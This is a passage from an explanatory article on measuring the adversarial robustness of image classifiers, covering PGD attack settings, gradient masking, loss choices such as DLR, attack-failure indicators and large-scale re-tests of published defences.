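The second logit-pairing re-test shows how much images can differ. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained LSQ and CLP networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They tested 1,000 images with a budget of 76.5 levels.

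| PGD settings | LSQ accuracy | CLP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| 40 iterations, step 2.55, one run | 70.6% | 62.4% |
| 200 iterations, step 50, one run | 39.0% | 29.1% |
| 200 iterations, step 50, 10,000 restarts | 5.0% | 4.1% |

The first PGD row uses the default settings of 40 steps of 2.55 levels each. These steps can move a colour value by at most 102 levels, but its permitted range spans 153. Longer runs with larger steps lowered each network's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, and restarts removed most of the remaining accuracy.

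One run with the stronger settings broke about 61% of the images that the LSQ network had labelled correctly. After 10,000 restarts, 5% were still unbroken, whereas ten restarts would have left fewer than one in 10,000 if *p* were 0.61 for every image. Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final loss from 10,000 restarts on single images for the CLP network. On some images, the attack reached a loss of 2.3 only from a good starting point. At that loss, the network gives the correct digit a probability of 10%, and at any higher loss it must give another digit a higher probability than the correct one.

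Restarts on this scale take a lot of computation. The strongest attack in the table computes up to 2 million gradients per image, 50,000 times as many as the default. Carlini and colleagues mention that using at least ten random starting points has worked in earlier studies. Ten starts are practical to run but would miss many images with a small *p*.

Giving every image the same number of iterations is also wasteful. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) fix a total number of iterations for the whole test set. They found that attacks are less likely to succeed on images whose loss stays low, so their attack abandons a growing share of those images at each restart and gives the iterations to the others. For example, 100,000 iterations allow 100 for each of 1,000 images, or 200 each if half the images are dropped. The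 attack also uses its early successes to choose better starting points. Liu and colleagues report lower robust accuracy than existing methods on nearly 50 defences, with about a tenth of the iterations. Abandoned images are counted as robust, so the result is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy.

Results from gradient-free attacks also depend on the attack's settings. AutoAttack runs Square Attack once with 5,000 queries, which left the defence by Xiao and colleagues with 20.44% robust accuracy. When Croce and Hein used 10,000 queries and ten restarts, its robust accuracy was 8.0% on 500 images.

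### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong label. The untargeted goal is easier to reach, since any targeted success is also an untargeted one. But even when any wrong label counts, targeting the wrong labels one at a time is often a better way to find an error.

Suppose the correct label is "dog". At the original image, making the picture more like a cat raises the loss fastest, but within the budget the model's score for "cat" always stays just below its score for "dog". The score for "horse" rises more slowly at first but would eventually exceed the score for "dog". An untargeted attack may follow the gradient towards "cat" and get stuck, whereas an attack targeted at "horse" finds the error.

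Croce and Hein compared untargeted and targeted versions of Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. They ran the untargeted version with five restarts, and the targeted version once for each of the nine wrong classes that scored highest on the original image. The targeted version gave a lower accuracy for 35 of 36 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The drop was 1.75 points for the network by Mądry and colleagues but 12.48 points for one by Kim and Wang, from 48.41% to 35.93%. Some of the difference may reflect extra computation, because nine runs of 100 iterations take almost twice as much as five. On MNIST, the targeted version was weaker on six of nine networks, leaving accuracy up to 1.41 points higher.

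Under a targeted threat model, an attack succeeds only if it produces one randomly chosen label. Kannan and colleagues tested ALP on ImageNet this way, citing earlier advice to use targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this advice does not extend to showing that a defence is secure, because a defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks. The choice made little difference for the released ALP network, which had 0.6% accuracy under targeted attack and 0.1% under untargeted attack. The gap could be much wider on a network that is harder to break.

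Subtracting a targeted attack's success rate from 100% doesn't give robust accuracy, because an attack can miss its target label and still cause a misclassification. Engstrom and colleagues' attack produced the chosen label on 98.6% of images and left 0.6% correctly labelled. The model gave the remaining 0.8% another wrong label.

### Changes in ranking

If stronger settings lowered every defence's accuracy by the same amount, weak settings would at least rank the defences correctly. They don't. Mosbach and colleagues also tested networks on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16 levels and 1,000 images:

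| Training method | 10 iterations, step 2, one run | 400 iterations, step 4, one run | 400 iterations, step 4, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSQ | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training, half the images | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Adversarial training, all images | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Adversarial training uses adversarial examples, here for half or all of the training images. Under the default settings LSQ looks best by more than 3 points, but with 400 iterations it is already last. ALP stays ahead of adversarial training, though by a smaller margin. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that ALP may provide some real robustness, but they could not rule out that it only makes the loss harder for an attack to maximize.

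Their results for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, show a similar reversal. Under the default attack, an ALP network that Kannan and colleagues had released scored 31.8%, while a network with adversarial training on all images scored 25.5%. Under the strongest attack, the ALP network fell to 3.6% and the other to 16.3%. On MNIST, adding ALP to adversarial training raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.6% under the default attack but lowered it from 88.0% to 85.7% under the strongest one. This smaller reversal needs more caution because, with 1,000 images, each of the last two figures has a sampling margin of at least 2 points.

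Dong and colleagues found in 2019 that the ranking of defences can change with the number of iterations as well as with ε, which is why the curves of TRADES and PGD-AT cross. They recommend plotting accuracy against the number of iterations or queries, and call a defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 iterations more resistant than one whose accuracy does so after 10. This extra resistance is useful if the attacker has to pay for each query or might get caught, but makes very little difference if the attacker has a copy of the model and can easily run another 90 iterations.

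Dong and colleagues attacked every defence with the same parameters and left the effect of those parameters to later work. Identical settings can make a comparison unfair. Croce and Hein's step-size results show that one setting can be close to the best for one network and 9 points short of the best for another. A comparison is fairer if the same effort goes into finding the most damaging settings for each defence.

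### Checking for convergence

An attack has converged when running it for longer no longer finds more errors. Carlini and colleagues recommend three checks:

1. Plot the attack's success rate against the number of iterations, for at least a few inputs. If the curve is still rising at the end, the attack needs more iterations.
2. Double the number of iterations. If the success rate goes up, the original number was too small.
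3. Try other step sizes. The number of iterations needed is roughly proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size, so a smaller step usually needs a longer run.

For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255, they say that white-box attacks with a step size of 1 level generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, while gradient-free attacks may need over 100,000 queries. They see few realistic threat models in which an attacker could compute 100 iterations but not 1,000, so there is little reason to stop at 100 if the curve is still rising.

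A poor attack can pass both of the first two checks. In the earlier example, the colour value jumps between 120 and 124, so the curve is flat and doubling the iterations changes nothing. Only a different step size reveals the problem. Restarts also need their own check, because each run may converge to a poor local maximum.

The 2026 paper *Geometry Is Not Robustness* still uses a short attack, with 20 iterations, a step of ε/4 and three restarts, to measure robust accuracy on small greyscale pictures of clothing. It justifies 20 iterations on the grounds that the loss had levelled off by then. This suggests that the attack had converged at that step size, but another step size or more restarts might still find new adversarial examples. The paper also reports that average loss curves looked alike for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies, so the shape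 of such a curve is a poor guide to robustness.

Carlini and colleagues add basic tests for errors in the attack. An iterative attack should do better than a single-step one, and a larger budget should never lower the success rate. With a very large budget, accuracy should fall to random guessing. For instance, an attacker who can change each pixel by half the full colour range can turn any image plain grey, so apparent accuracy at that budget is a sign of a faulty attack.

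### What a paper has to state

"PGD-20 at ε = 8/255" gives the attack, the number of iterations and the budget. To reproduce a robustness figure, a reader also needs:

- the distance measure and the scale of the colour values, since 76.5 on a scale of 0 to 255 is 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1
- the number of test images, how the researchers chose them, and whether images that the model already gets wrong count
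- the loss that the attack maximises, and the code that implements the attack
- the step size, any rule for changing it, and any momentum
- the starting point and the number of restarts
- whether the attack is targeted, and if so, how many target labels it tries and how it picks them
- whether an error at any iteration counts, and whether the score takes the worst case over restarts
- the exact trained network, since even a perfect description of the attack cannot reproduce a result on a model that nobody else has

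Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to explain how they chose the settings. A result is better evidence when the step size was tuned on the defence being tested than when it was a software library's default. Mosbach and colleagues, for example, searched over step sizes and iteration counts before adding restarts. They also published their code and models, so other researchers can reproduce both the 70.6% and the 5.0% for their LSQ network.

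## How does gradient masking make a defence look stronger than it is?

More iterations and a better step size help PGD only if the gradient points towards higher loss. Some defences, deliberately or by accident, produce gradients that don't, and PGD then fails however long it runs.

True robust accuracy depends only on the label that the model gives to each permitted image, not on its gradients. A defence makes a model more robust if it changes those labels so that fewer permitted images cause errors. If it spoils the gradients but leaves the labels unchanged, the same images still cause errors, but PGD can no longer follow the gradients to find them.

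Uesato and colleagues point out that anyone can make a classifier's gradients useless to a gradient-based attack. One way is to replace a normally trained network's output probabilities with a 1 for the top class and a 0 for every other class. Each image keeps its label, but the output now stays constant until the label changes, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow. The normally trained network in the RobustBench ranking labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly. After this change, it would still score 94.78% under a PGD attack that starts from the original image, although its true robust accuracy would remain 0%.

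In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

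Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of gradient masking. A **shattered gradient** is missing or wrong because some step of the model has no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network sees it. Values of 115 and 116 both become 112, so the measured slope is zero. But an attacker who can change each value by up to 8 levels can raise 115 to 123, which rounds to 128, so the network's input moves by 16 levels. JPEG compression masks gradients in the same way because it also rounds values.

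To attack such a defence, Athalye and colleagues run the rounding step as usual when they compute the model's answer, but treat it as if it did nothing when they compute the gradient. If *g* is the rounding step and *f* the network,

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\ \approx\ \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

A slope of 1 is a fair substitute for the true slope of *g* because *g*(*x*) is close to *x*. Athalye and colleagues call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), and it can replace any troublesome layer with a smooth approximation. Each step is slightly off, so the attack often needs more iterations. The approximation has to be kept out of the forward calculation, because when Athalye and colleagues used it there too, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

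**Stochastic gradients** come from randomised defences, such as one that resizes and pads each image by random amounts before classifying it. A gradient from a single pass is computed for only one random size and position, which change on the next pass. Attackers can find a usable direction for altering the image by averaging gradients over many random draws.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** come from very long calculations. PixelDefend, for example, purifies an image before classifying it, by searching for a nearby image to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. The gradient has to pass back through every step of that search, and the chain rule multiplies the slopes of the steps. If each of 100 steps has a slope of 0.5, the product is about 8×10⁻³¹. If each has a slope of 1.5, it is about 4×10¹⁷. Athalye and colleagues propose that the attacker search only among images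 that purification would leave unchanged, so the gradient can skip the long calculation.

Masking can also arise without any such component. Uesato and colleagues cite a finding by Tramèr and colleagues that adversarial training against a single-step attack can produce masking, because the network learns to make the single step point the wrong way. The same code may produce masking in some training runs and not in others.

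### A gradient that rounds to zero

Large logits alone can make a gradient vanish. Croce and Hein explain this with the gradient of the cross-entropy loss:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y) = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Here *zᵢ* is the logit of class *i*, *pᵢ* is its probability and *y* is the correct class. As the model becomes more confident in the correct class, *p_y* approaches 1 and the other probabilities approach 0, so every term shrinks.

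Suppose there are only two classes, and the logit for "dog" is 110 higher than the logit for "cat". The probability of "cat" is

$$p_{\text{cat}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{110}} \approx 1.7\times10^{-48}$$

and the gradient simplifies to *p*_cat(∇*z*_cat − ∇*z*_dog). The part in brackets is exactly what the attacker needs, since it tells how to raise "cat" relative to "dog". In exact arithmetic the tiny factor in front would do no harm, because PGD keeps only the sign of each entry. But the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 1.4×10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore rounds *p*_cat to zero, which makes the whole gradient zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD adds nothing to the image, and after 1,000 iterations the image is still where it started.

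Dividing both logits by ten reduces the gap to 11, raises the probability of "cat" to about 1.7×10⁻⁵, and restores the gradient. This doesn't change which logit is higher on any image, so the two versions of the model always predict the same label. They have the same true robust accuracy, but PGD with cross-entropy can give them very different scores.

Croce and Hein tried this on a real network, a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 iterations of PGD on 1,000 images after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without any division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Division alone was enough to bring the measured accuracy much closer to the truth. Their other tests of the same network, on the full test set with a budget of 0.031 (about 8 levels), show how large the error was:

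| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.30% |
| PGD with cross-entropy, step ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε | 78.94% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 78.94% |
| Square Attack (gradient-free) | 47.99% |
| PGD with the CW loss, step ε/4 | 40.28% |
| AutoAttack | 40.22% |

PGD and Auto-PGD each had five restarts. Adding momentum to PGD also left the cross-entropy result at exactly 78.94% for all three step sizes, because changing the step size has no effect when the update direction is zero.

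The network by Atzmon and colleagues is about as robust as some ordinary adversarially trained ones, so masking and real robustness can occur together. They had reported 43.17% accuracy under attack, only about 3 points above AutoAttack's figure. By contrast, nearly all the apparent robustness of a network by Pang and colleagues came from the choice of loss in the attack. Its accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% with a targeted version of the DLR loss.

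### How the DLR loss avoids the problem

The CW loss subtracts the logits directly, so it has no probabilities that could round to zero. But its gradient still grows and shrinks with the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask it too. Their Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss removes the scale altogether:

$$\text{DLR loss} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i\ -\ z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

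The denominator is the highest logit minus the third highest. Suppose an image shows a dog, and the logits are 130 for "dog", 20 for "cat" and 10 for "horse". The loss is −110/120, or about −0.92. Dividing all three logits by ten gives −11/12, which is the same value, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the loss either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right, and turns positive when another class overtakes the correct one. The denominator also pushes the attack towards images where the top two logits are close and the third is well below them, which are images whose label is about to change. The formula needs at least three classes, so it is undefined for the two-class model above.

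On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, PGD with the DLR loss gave 57.45%, 51.99% or 44.62%, depending on the step size. DLR did far better than cross-entropy there, but not as well as the CW loss. Across all the networks that Croce and Hein compared, the CW loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, so DLR is the safer choice if an evaluator can run only one.

DLR can also fail. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) tested a defence called Deep Neural Rejection, which has an extra class for suspicious inputs. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with DLR. The class scores tended to be almost equal on images unlike the training data, which made DLR's denominator extremely small and the loss useless. Trying both losses and keeping the worst case for each image protects an evaluator against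 either failure.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five patterns in attack results that suggest masking. In each, an attack that should do better does worse or no better.

**It can be a sign of gradient masking when a gradient-free attack beats a white-box attack.** A white-box attacker can use gradients as well as everything available to a gradient-free attacker, so a good white-box attack should break at least as many images. On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 47.99%, while one run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced it only to 79.67%. RobustBench now flags results where accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks.

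A small gap is weaker evidence of gradient masking. On MNIST, Square Attack matched or beat the other three attacks on all nine networks that Croce and Hein tested. It reduced the accuracy of the network by Mądry and colleagues to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for one run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Five restarts of Auto-PGD reduced it to 89.40%, so more than half of the gap came from using only one run.

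PGD recomputes the gradient at each of many small steps, so it should succeed at least as often as FGSM, which takes a single step. If FGSM succeeds more often, PGD has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss near the original image, which FGSM's longer step jumps over. Before concluding that the defence masks gradients, an evaluator should check that both success rates were measured on the same images. DEEPSEC compared rates measured on different images.

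**The model still classifies many images correctly under a huge perturbation budget.** Accuracy should fall to chance once the budget is large enough to turn every picture grey. With no limit, it should fall to zero, because the attacker can replace a photo of a dog with one of a cat. This is the most informative sign because the evaluator knows in advance what accuracy any model should have at these budgets.

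**A larger budget barely helps.** Athalye and colleagues expect a much larger budget to give a much higher success rate. If the rate levels off well below 100%, the attack is failing to use the larger perturbations the budget allows.

**Random search finds errors that PGD missed.** Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling at least 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget. Random sampling is very bad at finding rare errors, so if it succeeds on an image where PGD failed, PGD missed errors that are fairly common.

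According to Athalye and colleagues, Mądry and colleagues ran all of these tests on their own defence, adversarial training, and its gradients do not appear to be masked.

### SPSA

To check whether an attack is failing because of misleading gradients, an evaluator needs a strong attack that doesn't compute them. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an optimisation method from 1992. It estimates the gradient by changing all the colour values at once in a random pattern and measuring the effect on the margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit.

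For each pattern *vⱼ*, which holds a random +1 or −1 for every colour value, SPSA runs the model on the image with a small multiple of the pattern added and again with the same multiple subtracted. It then averages over *n* patterns:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{m(x+\delta v_j)-m(x-\delta v_j)}{2\delta}\,v_j$$

Here *m* is the margin and δ is the size of the change. Suppose an image has only two colour values, and the margin rises by 3 for each unit added to the first and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second.

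1. The pattern (+1, +1) changes the margin by 3 − 1 = 2 per unit. Multiplying by the pattern gives the estimate (2, 2).
2. The pattern (+1, −1) changes it by 3 + 1 = 4 per unit. The estimate is (4, −4).
3. The average of the two is (3, −1), the true gradient.

Each estimate is wrong because it attributes the combined effect of both colour values to each of them, but averaging the estimates cancels the errors. The attack then moves the image in the direction that lowers the margin, projects it back into the permitted region and repeats the process.

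A gradient measures the slope at a single point, whereas SPSA compares the model's outputs at points a fixed distance apart. With enough random perturbations, it can detect the overall trend of a function that rises in flat steps, such as one that includes rounding. SPSA also doesn't require computing gradients through a long purification process.

SPSA can take a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues averaged over 8,192 patterns per iteration and allowed up to 100 iterations, or about 1.6 million runs of the model for one image, although many attacks finished in fewer than ten iterations. With fewer patterns, SPSA can fail even against a network with no defence. An undefended ImageNet network kept 29% accuracy with 256 patterns per iteration, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192. A gradient-free attack may therefore do worse than PGD because it ran too few queries, so that result doesn't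 rule out gradient masking.

Uesato and colleagues re-tested five defences, using SPSA where they expected the gradients to be useless and also on adversarial training as a check. They first repeated each defence's original kind of evaluation:

| Defence and budget | Original kind of attack | New attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, ImageNet, 2 levels | Transfer | SPSA | 15% | 0% |
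| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Transfer | SPSA | 75% | 10% |
| Guided denoiser, ImageNet, 2 levels | Transfer | PGD on the whole model | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing, ImageNet, 2 levels | Transfer | Averaged gradients | 36% | 1% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10, 8 levels | PGD | SPSA | 47% | 51% |

The PixelDefend figure comes from only 100 images, because each run of the model includes the slow purification step. Uesato and colleagues warn that this slowness may itself hide errors, and that a longer attack might find more of them.

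The guided denoiser, a network that cleans the image before classification, had usable gradients, so gradient masking played no part in its original "white-box" test. That test attacked the classifier without the denoiser and then transferred the images to the defended model, when it should have attacked the two together.

For comparison, against adversarial training, SPSA did slightly worse than PGD overall and succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. An evaluator should see roughly this result when a defence does not mask gradients. Uesato and colleagues call the evidence "far from conclusive", because both attacks could miss the same errors.

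### Indicators of attack failure

The warning signs come from comparing the results of several attacks. Pintor and colleagues instead inspect a single attack as it runs. They propose six indicators and a remedy for the problem each one detects.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the software can't compute it | Replace the faulty step with an approximation such as BPDA |
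| Unstable predictions | The loss varies sharply among points very close to the image | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack found an error on the way but ended on a harmless image | Keep the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving at the end | Use more iterations or a larger step |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a substitute model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
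| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no budget limit | Change the loss |

Two of these need a threshold. For unstable predictions, the evaluator draws *s* points close to the image, computes the loss *Lᵢ* at each, and compares it with the loss *L₀* at the image itself:

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

Pintor and colleagues use 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the image, and the indicator fires if *V* is at least 10%. If the loss is 2.0 at the image and differs by 0.5 on average at the neighbouring points, *V* is 25%, and the gradient at any one point gives little information about the loss around it.

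The test for incomplete optimisation compares the improvement over the last ten iterations with the improvement over the whole run. If the last ten account for more than 1% of the total, the attack stopped too early. Suppose an attack lowers a loss from 5.0 to 1.2 after 90 iterations and to 1.0 after 100. The last ten iterations supplied 0.2 of the total fall of 4.0, or 5%, so the attack should have run for longer.

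Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences, most already known to have misleading evaluations, and fixed the faults they found. They measured each accuracy on 100 images.

| Defence | Indicators that fired in the original evaluation | Original | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| Defence by Xiao and colleagues | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
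| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| A set of attack detectors | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

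Defensive distillation is an example of the logit problem, because it trains a network in a way that saturates its last layer. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the network's accuracy at 99%. Computing the loss from the logits instead of probabilities reduced accuracy to 1%, and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 0%. The ensemble defence broke when PGD simply ran for longer, with 100 iterations instead of the ten used in its original evaluation.

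Silent success is a programming fault in which an attack returns the last image it tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

No indicator fired for PGD attacks on two controls, an undefended network with 0% accuracy under attack and an adversarially trained one with 48%. The indicators fired on six published defences that Pintor and colleagues tested with Auto-PGD. Even with no limit on perturbation size, the attack failed on at least two of ten images for every defence, and on all ten for one by Stutz and colleagues with a measured accuracy of 90%. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. These failures are a good reason to try other attacks, but they don't establish that the published figures are far too high. The errors that the unlimited attack missed may be far from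 the original image, and the published accuracy counts only errors within 8/255.

### Does a flat curve rule out masking?

Papers that propose new defences often include a short check for gradient masking. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) presents a form of adversarial training that reuses adversarial examples from earlier passes through the training images. The paper checks for masking by attacking one of its CIFAR-10 networks with increasing numbers of iterations and then of restarts.

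| PGD iterations | Accuracy | Restarts (40 iterations each) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52.23% | 1 | 52.23% |
| 200 | 52.13% | 5 | 51.94% |
| 500 | 52.10% | 10 | 51.86% |
| 1,000 | 52.10% | 20 | 51.82% |

They conclude from the small decreases that the attack is close to its full strength and that the network is free of masking. The numbers support the claim about the attack, since running it for longer gains almost nothing, but not the claim about masking, because a zero gradient also produces a flat curve. If PGD never moves the image, its result after 1,000 iterations is the same as after 40. Restarts do little to help, since each one tries another random point and stays there.

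On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, every cross-entropy attack with five restarts gave a robust accuracy of 78.94%, whatever the step size, and almost every gradient entry was zero. Extending those attacks would almost certainly have left the figure unchanged, about 39 points above AutoAttack's result.

Mahdi and colleagues report better evidence about gradient masking elsewhere in their paper. Their main CIFAR-10 network classifies 83.08% of unaltered images correctly, and its accuracy falls to 52.97% under PGD with 40 iterations and five restarts. PGD could hardly break 30% of the test images at a budget of 8/255 if the gradients were useless. Accuracy is 49.79% under AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack. Masking as severe as that in the network by Atzmon and colleagues is therefore unlikely.

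The same results show that a plateau reveals little about the true robust accuracy. On the main network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.2 points lower than under PGD with cross-entropy, and switching PGD to the CW loss gave 50.89%. (The flat curve comes from a network trained for 50 passes through the data, while the main results used 70, so the curve's 52.10% is not directly comparable.) For MART, another training method in the same comparison, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack was 5.5 points. MART scored a point higher than TRADES under PGD but 1.6 points lower under AutoAttack.

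*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tests its defence with several kinds of attack, including PGD, the CW attack and AutoAttack. The defence, HICAT, tries to stop a network from relying on misleading backgrounds, and it keeps 54.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. A combined AutoAttack score guards against relying on one poorly chosen loss function, but it doesn't show whether the gradient-free Square Attack beat the gradient-based attacks, which would be a warning sign of masking. Checking for this requires the separate result of each attack.

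A more direct check is to count how many gradient entries are exactly zero, as Croce and Hein did. This takes almost no extra computation, because the attack computes the gradients anyway. It would detect the logit problem at once, but not a large gradient that points the wrong way.

### Passing every check

A defence can show none of these six signs and still have harmful images that the attacks missed. Suppose that only one permitted change in a billion to some image causes an error, while the loss slopes smoothly upwards to a peak elsewhere at which the model still classifies the image correctly. PGD climbs to that peak and converges. FGSM does no better, and SPSA, which follows an estimate of the same slope, probably ends up in the same place. An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds easily, because it can reach other errors further away. A random search with 100,000 samples has about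 a 0.01% chance of finding the nearby error. The gradients are also neither zero nor unstable.

Athalye and colleagues accept that their signs of masking may not cover every case. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't prove that a program has none. Uesato and colleagues suggest that evaluators ask, before running an attack, whether it would find harmful inputs if the model had any. Evaluators can often tell from the design of the defence. For instance, a transfer attack has no particular reason to succeed if the defence adds a processing step that the substitute model lacks.

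An adaptive attack starts from that kind of reasoning. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that uses a generative model to flag unlikely images. It caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples that ordinary PGD produced, while wrongly flagging 1% of normal images. The gradients were sound and PGD fooled the classifier, but the attack took no account of the detector. Uesato and colleagues then added a penalty for unlikely images to the quantity that PGD minimises:

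$$\text{margin}(x) + \lambda\,\bigl(-\log p_{\text{gen}}(x)\bigr)$$

Here *p*_gen(*x*) is the probability that the generative model assigns to the image, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With the same detection threshold, the detector now caught none of the adversarial examples. The generative model assigned them higher probabilities than the original photographs.

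## How far did published results fall when they were tested again?

Between 2018 and 2020, three groups of researchers re-tested published defences on a large scale. Nearly every robustness figure they checked fell. Some defences lost less than a percentage point, while others lost all of their reported robustness.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues took their nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They tested every accepted paper that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. One of the nine was a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its authors had not intended as a defence. The team broke six defences completely and a seventh partially, but could not push the other two below their claimed robustness. The table gives some of their results, with ℓ∞ budgets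 in levels of colour value.

| Defence | Test | Claimed | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 80% | 30% |
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 46% | 9% |
| Input transformations (the best of five) | ImageNet, ℓ2 budget | over 60% | 0% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 4 levels | 16% | 15% |

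Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. On a scale of 0 to 1 with ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The code changes in jumps, so PGD has no gradient to follow. The researchers who proposed the defence therefore built their own attack on the codes, trained a network to withstand it, and measured 80% accuracy under the same attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth slope when computing the gradient, and their attack reduced accuracy to 30%. The network had learned to resist a weak attack, and adding the encoding had made it less robust, since adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same budget.

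The original paper's results included a warning sign, because adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, reduced it only to 80%.

Athalye and colleagues got 9% for PixelDefend with an approximated gradient. Uesato and colleagues independently got 10% with SPSA, which supports that result.

The two defences that held up were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and cascade adversarial training, which trains a second network on adversarial examples made for a first. Cascade training did reach its claimed 16% accuracy, but that is weak. According to Athalye and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% accuracy at the same perturbation budget.

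### Thirteen defences that had mostly faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether this had made the published figures reliable. They chose thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, all leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported their results for every one. Their attacks reduced the performance of all thirteen to substantially below what had been claimed. Twelve of the thirteen research teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

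None of this required new techniques. Authors had often made the mistake of reusing an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own.

One of the thirteen uses error-correcting codes. It trains several networks, each of which answers a different yes-or-no question about the image, and picks the class whose code word best matches the answers. Its authors claimed 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels. They also reported nearly 40% at a budget of half the colour range, which is enough to turn any image plain grey. They took the falling curve as evidence against gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues took the 40% as evidence for it and looked for the cause in the code. The software applied a chain of logarithms and exponentials to the networks' outputs, which made the gradients numerically unstable. The new attack came in two stages:

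1. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and switched to the CW loss. Accuracy fell below 20%.
2. They targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five starting points for each, and counted an error at any iteration. Accuracy fell below 5%.

A second example, *The Odds are Odd*, detects adversarial examples by adding random noise to the image and checking how far the class scores shift. The paper claimed to catch 71.4% of attacks at 8 levels. Standard attacks are easy to spot this way. PGD pushes the model to unusually high confidence, while attacks that search for the smallest change that flips the label stop just past that point, so a little noise flips it back.

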